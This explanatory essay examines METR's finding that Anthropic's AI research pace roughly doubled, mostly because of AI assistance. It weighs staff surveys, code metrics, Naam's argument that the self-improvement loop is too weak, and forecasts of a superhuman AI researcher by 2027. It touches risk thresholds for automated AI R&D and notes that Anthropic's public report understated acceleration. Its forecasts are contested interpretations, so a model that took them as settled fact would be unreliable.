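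The result for all developers is lower than for Anthropic alone, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. In the first case, Anthropic's speed-up would look larger than it was. If its models gained 8 points a year before October 2025 and 15 afterwards, the pace rose by a factor of 1.9. If the true earlier gain was 11 points a year, the pace rose by a factor of only 1.4. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

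METR's other main worry is that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Models may be improving more slowly at work such as choosing a research direction, where nobody can check the answer straight away. But METR also thinks it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates rose again recently and the index has at times understated how much more useful the models had become.

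The estimate also depends on models that the public hasn't seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR knew as Models 2, 3 and 4 and which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump in the spring and otherwise steady progress, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. They are strong evidence, but three models at the end of a series have a large effect on its slope, and a disappointing next model could lower the estimate considerably.

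METR's researchers had not expected this result, because they thought diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power made a marked acceleration unlikely. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Evidence deserves some extra weight when it changes the minds of the people who collected it, though the METR team still disagreed among themselves after seeing it.

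Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that, in response, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

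That is a plausible reason for secrecy, and the outsiders who saw the evidence had no product to sell. But a second team might have read it differently, because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, because that power was growing no faster than before. Other causes, such as good ideas, are still possible. METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain.

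The 80% figure is AI's share of the acceleration, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the pace has doubled and the causes' effects add together, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. If the effects multiply, AI alone would have raised it to 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times the old one. Either way, METR's central estimates put AI's own contribution a little below a doubling.

The pace of AI progress picked up in October 2025, but METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* likewise found that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's leading model that spring. So the date when progress sped up is not good evidence that AI caused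 it. Stronger evidence would be a pace that kept rising as the models took on more of the research.

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. The table combines figures that Todd and The Indian Express give for 2026.

| Model in use | How many times as productive staff felt |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | 2 (median) |
| Mythos Preview, spring | 4 (geometric mean) |
| Mythos 5, summer | About 6 (average) |
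| Best internal model, October | About 12 (average) |

If the staff were right, one of them could now do in a month what used to take a year. But the October figure comes partly from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program, which METR considers very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. People put little effort into their answers, and making an employee faster doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. For example, a researcher who writes a program in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for chips to run it on.

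People are also poor judges of their own speed. METR ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers on open-source projects and found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed them down. Todd cites METR's finding that software engineers greatly overestimated the benefit of AI tools.

Better AI tools have made new trials an unreliable way to check the staff's figures. In its February progress report, METR (2026) explains that some developers declined to take part in the follow-up trial and others kept some of their work out of it. A programmer who expects AI to save two days on a task has good reason not to enter it in a trial that might forbid AI. The remaining tasks are then the ones AI helps with least, so the trial understates the benefit.

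Surveys avoid that problem but again rely on people's overconfident estimates. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent estimated a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work, depending on the question, and a 3 times increase in speed. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

Counting output gives another estimate. Anthropic has said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there can achieve, though others at METR disagree.

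A common formula in economics illustrates how such an inference works:

research = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

The exponent s measures how much research depends on code. If s is 0.4 and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times the research. But Kwa assumes that a line of code today is worth as much as one from before 2025. If AI writes two lines where a person would have written one, useful code has risen only fourfold, which gives about 1.7 times the research.

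Anthropic reported in September that Claude, supervised by people, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if Claude did that 26% instantly, the company would be only about 1.35 times as fast, so most of the measured speed-up would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead. This agrees with Anthropic's statement to METR that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few contributions entirely by itself.

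Todd later extrapolated from Anthropic's data in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The forecast depends on which curve is fitted to the data. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 51% in February 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, on which the ratio of Claude's share to everyone else's grows by the same factor every six months, reaches about 92%. Two points aren't enough to determine which curve is right, and the last few per cent may contain the hardest work.

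### Why Anthropic's earlier figures were lower

Anthropic had published lower estimates in the months before METR's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public risk report from August, in which the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in September, in Claude Opus 5.5's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae explains that METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

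Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" and METR's "around twice" differ partly because Anthropic was writing about the effect of AI, while METR's figure covers acceleration from every cause. Given METR's estimate of 80% for AI, the two statements are compatible. They also refer to different dates, with METR's conclusion being about October.

Anthropic and METR also disagreed about how to describe the same evidence. Brinsa compares Anthropic's public report with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

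METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's argument is the more convincing one, because the uncertainty is too large for anyone to tell 1.97 from 2.03, and a reader who sees "not yet" will imagine a larger gap.

The difference matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy contains thresholds for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' review, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said she thinks the company has passed the policy's threshold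 for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis and state its position.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It objected to the small sample and wording of a staff survey, and said the argument did not account for the possibility of a substantial acceleration in research.

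### The pace across the whole industry

Public models show an earlier acceleration that had little to do with AI improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and ever-steepening ones, to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. This check matters because a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering.

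*METR Time Horizons* finds the same change in METR's best-known measure, the length of programming task that a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. It had doubled every seven months, but on the new trend it doubles every three and a half months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Epoch AI's index also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024.

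Progress can double in speed when people find a better way to train models. METR's result doesn't merely measure that change again, because its comparison period begins in March 2024. But the earlier change is a reason for caution about the latest acceleration, which could also include a one-time gain from a new method.

More recent figures from Epoch AI show little further acceleration among the leading public models. In data up to 1 September 2026, its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year. If 14 points a year is the usual pace, the rise between those two models was about 1.1 times as fast, far short of a doubling.

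These figures don't contradict METR's. A company can speed up while the industry's best score rises steadily, for instance if the company was behind and is catching up. Anthropic's internal models are also missing from the public record. If they are as good as METR's data suggest, and the company releases them or their successors, Epoch AI's index should rise noticeably faster. If it doesn't, Anthropic's slow start is the more likely explanation for much of the 1.9 figure.

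### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, an essay from late September (Naam, 2026), he argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He says AI's abilities have risen enormously without signs of runaway acceleration.

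In a simplified version of the loop, people make one unit of improvement, the better AI then produces r more units, those produce r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total improvement is 1 ÷ (1 − r) units.

| Further improvement from each unit (r) | Total from one unit of human progress |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.44 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

In this version, a loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has an r between 0.1 and 0.2. AI then adds 11% to 25% to what people achieve, and progress stops if people stop working on it. Naam's own estimate comes from a more detailed model.

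METR's figures imply a stronger loop. If AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.8 times the old one, r is about 0.44. That is at least twice the range above, but less than half what a self-sustaining loop needs. A doubled pace is therefore compatible with Naam's conclusion, even if he underestimated the feedback. The dispute is about whether r will keep rising as AI takes over more of the work.

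Naam expects powerful forces to work against acceleration. Ideas become harder to find, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. If each year's improvement takes twice as much research as the last one, a laboratory whose AI tools double its research output every year will advance at a constant speed. Its staff could truthfully report that AI was making them far more productive even though progress had not accelerated.

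He also thinks real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that impressive numbers bring sharply diminishing returns. Anthropic's own figures fit that pattern. The company merged eight times as much code and its staff felt 12 times as productive, but the measured pace only about doubled.

METR's report, published six weeks after Naam's essay, weakens his claim that there are no signs of acceleration, at least for one company. METR also saw no strong diminishing returns, and no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress within 12 months. However, it changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the study and isn't confident in this finding. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding, because it is the part of the report most relevant to whether one doubling will lead to another.

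Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, remains undecided and notes that the case rests on many assumptions. Naam himself asks for better data and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, drew a very different conclusion from METR's report. It forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning a system that can take over AI research even if it can't do every other job. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, has moved his median date from around 2030 to 2027, and his colleagues also think 2027 is likely, according to their update, which Mowshowitz quotes in a post. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

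The forecasters calculate that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of their scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had put the chance of trends speeding up as they have at only about 4%. The forecasters think the main thing AI still lacks is "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. Once AI has that, they expect the remaining parts of research to follow.

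The forecasters say METR's report was the biggest influence on their update. The new forecast is therefore an interpretation of METR's evidence and adds little to it. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, both the report and the forecast are much weaker evidence.

Doubling the pace of progress also isn't enough to move a forecast from 2030 to 2027. Someone who expected a superhuman researcher in July 2030 had 44 months to wait when METR published its report. Halving that wait moves the date to September 2028. To reach 2027, a forecaster has to assume either that the pace will keep rising, which Naam disputes, or that less work remains than people used to think.

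Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". Barring a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also questions whether forecasters should react so strongly to the exact points on one company's graph. This criticism is fair, and it applies in both directions, because if one report can make a forecast three years earlier, one disappointing model could move it back nearly as far.

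### What each side should expect in 2027

Naam and the AI Futures Project both expect rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, so another year of impressive models won't show which is right. But their arguments lead to different expectations about the pace of progress and its causes. The figures in the table are inferences from those arguments and from the trends above.

| What to watch | If the loop is too weak to sustain itself | If progress is accelerating itself |
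|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace | Stays near twice the old rate, or falls | Rises to three or four times the old rate and keeps rising |
| Epoch AI's index | Gains around 14 to 16 points in the year | Gains clearly more, and more in the second half than in the first |
| Chips, money and staff | Have to grow quickly just to maintain the pace | May grow no faster than before while the pace still rises |
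| Choice of research ideas | People still make the choices that matter most | AI makes them as well as the best researchers do |

If there were a steady doubling throughout 2027, Naam would have to explain where it came from, and the AI Futures Project would have to explain why it led no further. Almost everything in the table would be quick to measure, but outsiders will need access like METR's to see most of it, and permission to publish more of what they find.

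A deliberate slowdown could hide whether AI progress is accelerating itself. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial slowdown. If the companies hold back, modest progress in 2027 will reveal little about how strong the loop is, unless they also disclose how much research they chose not to do.
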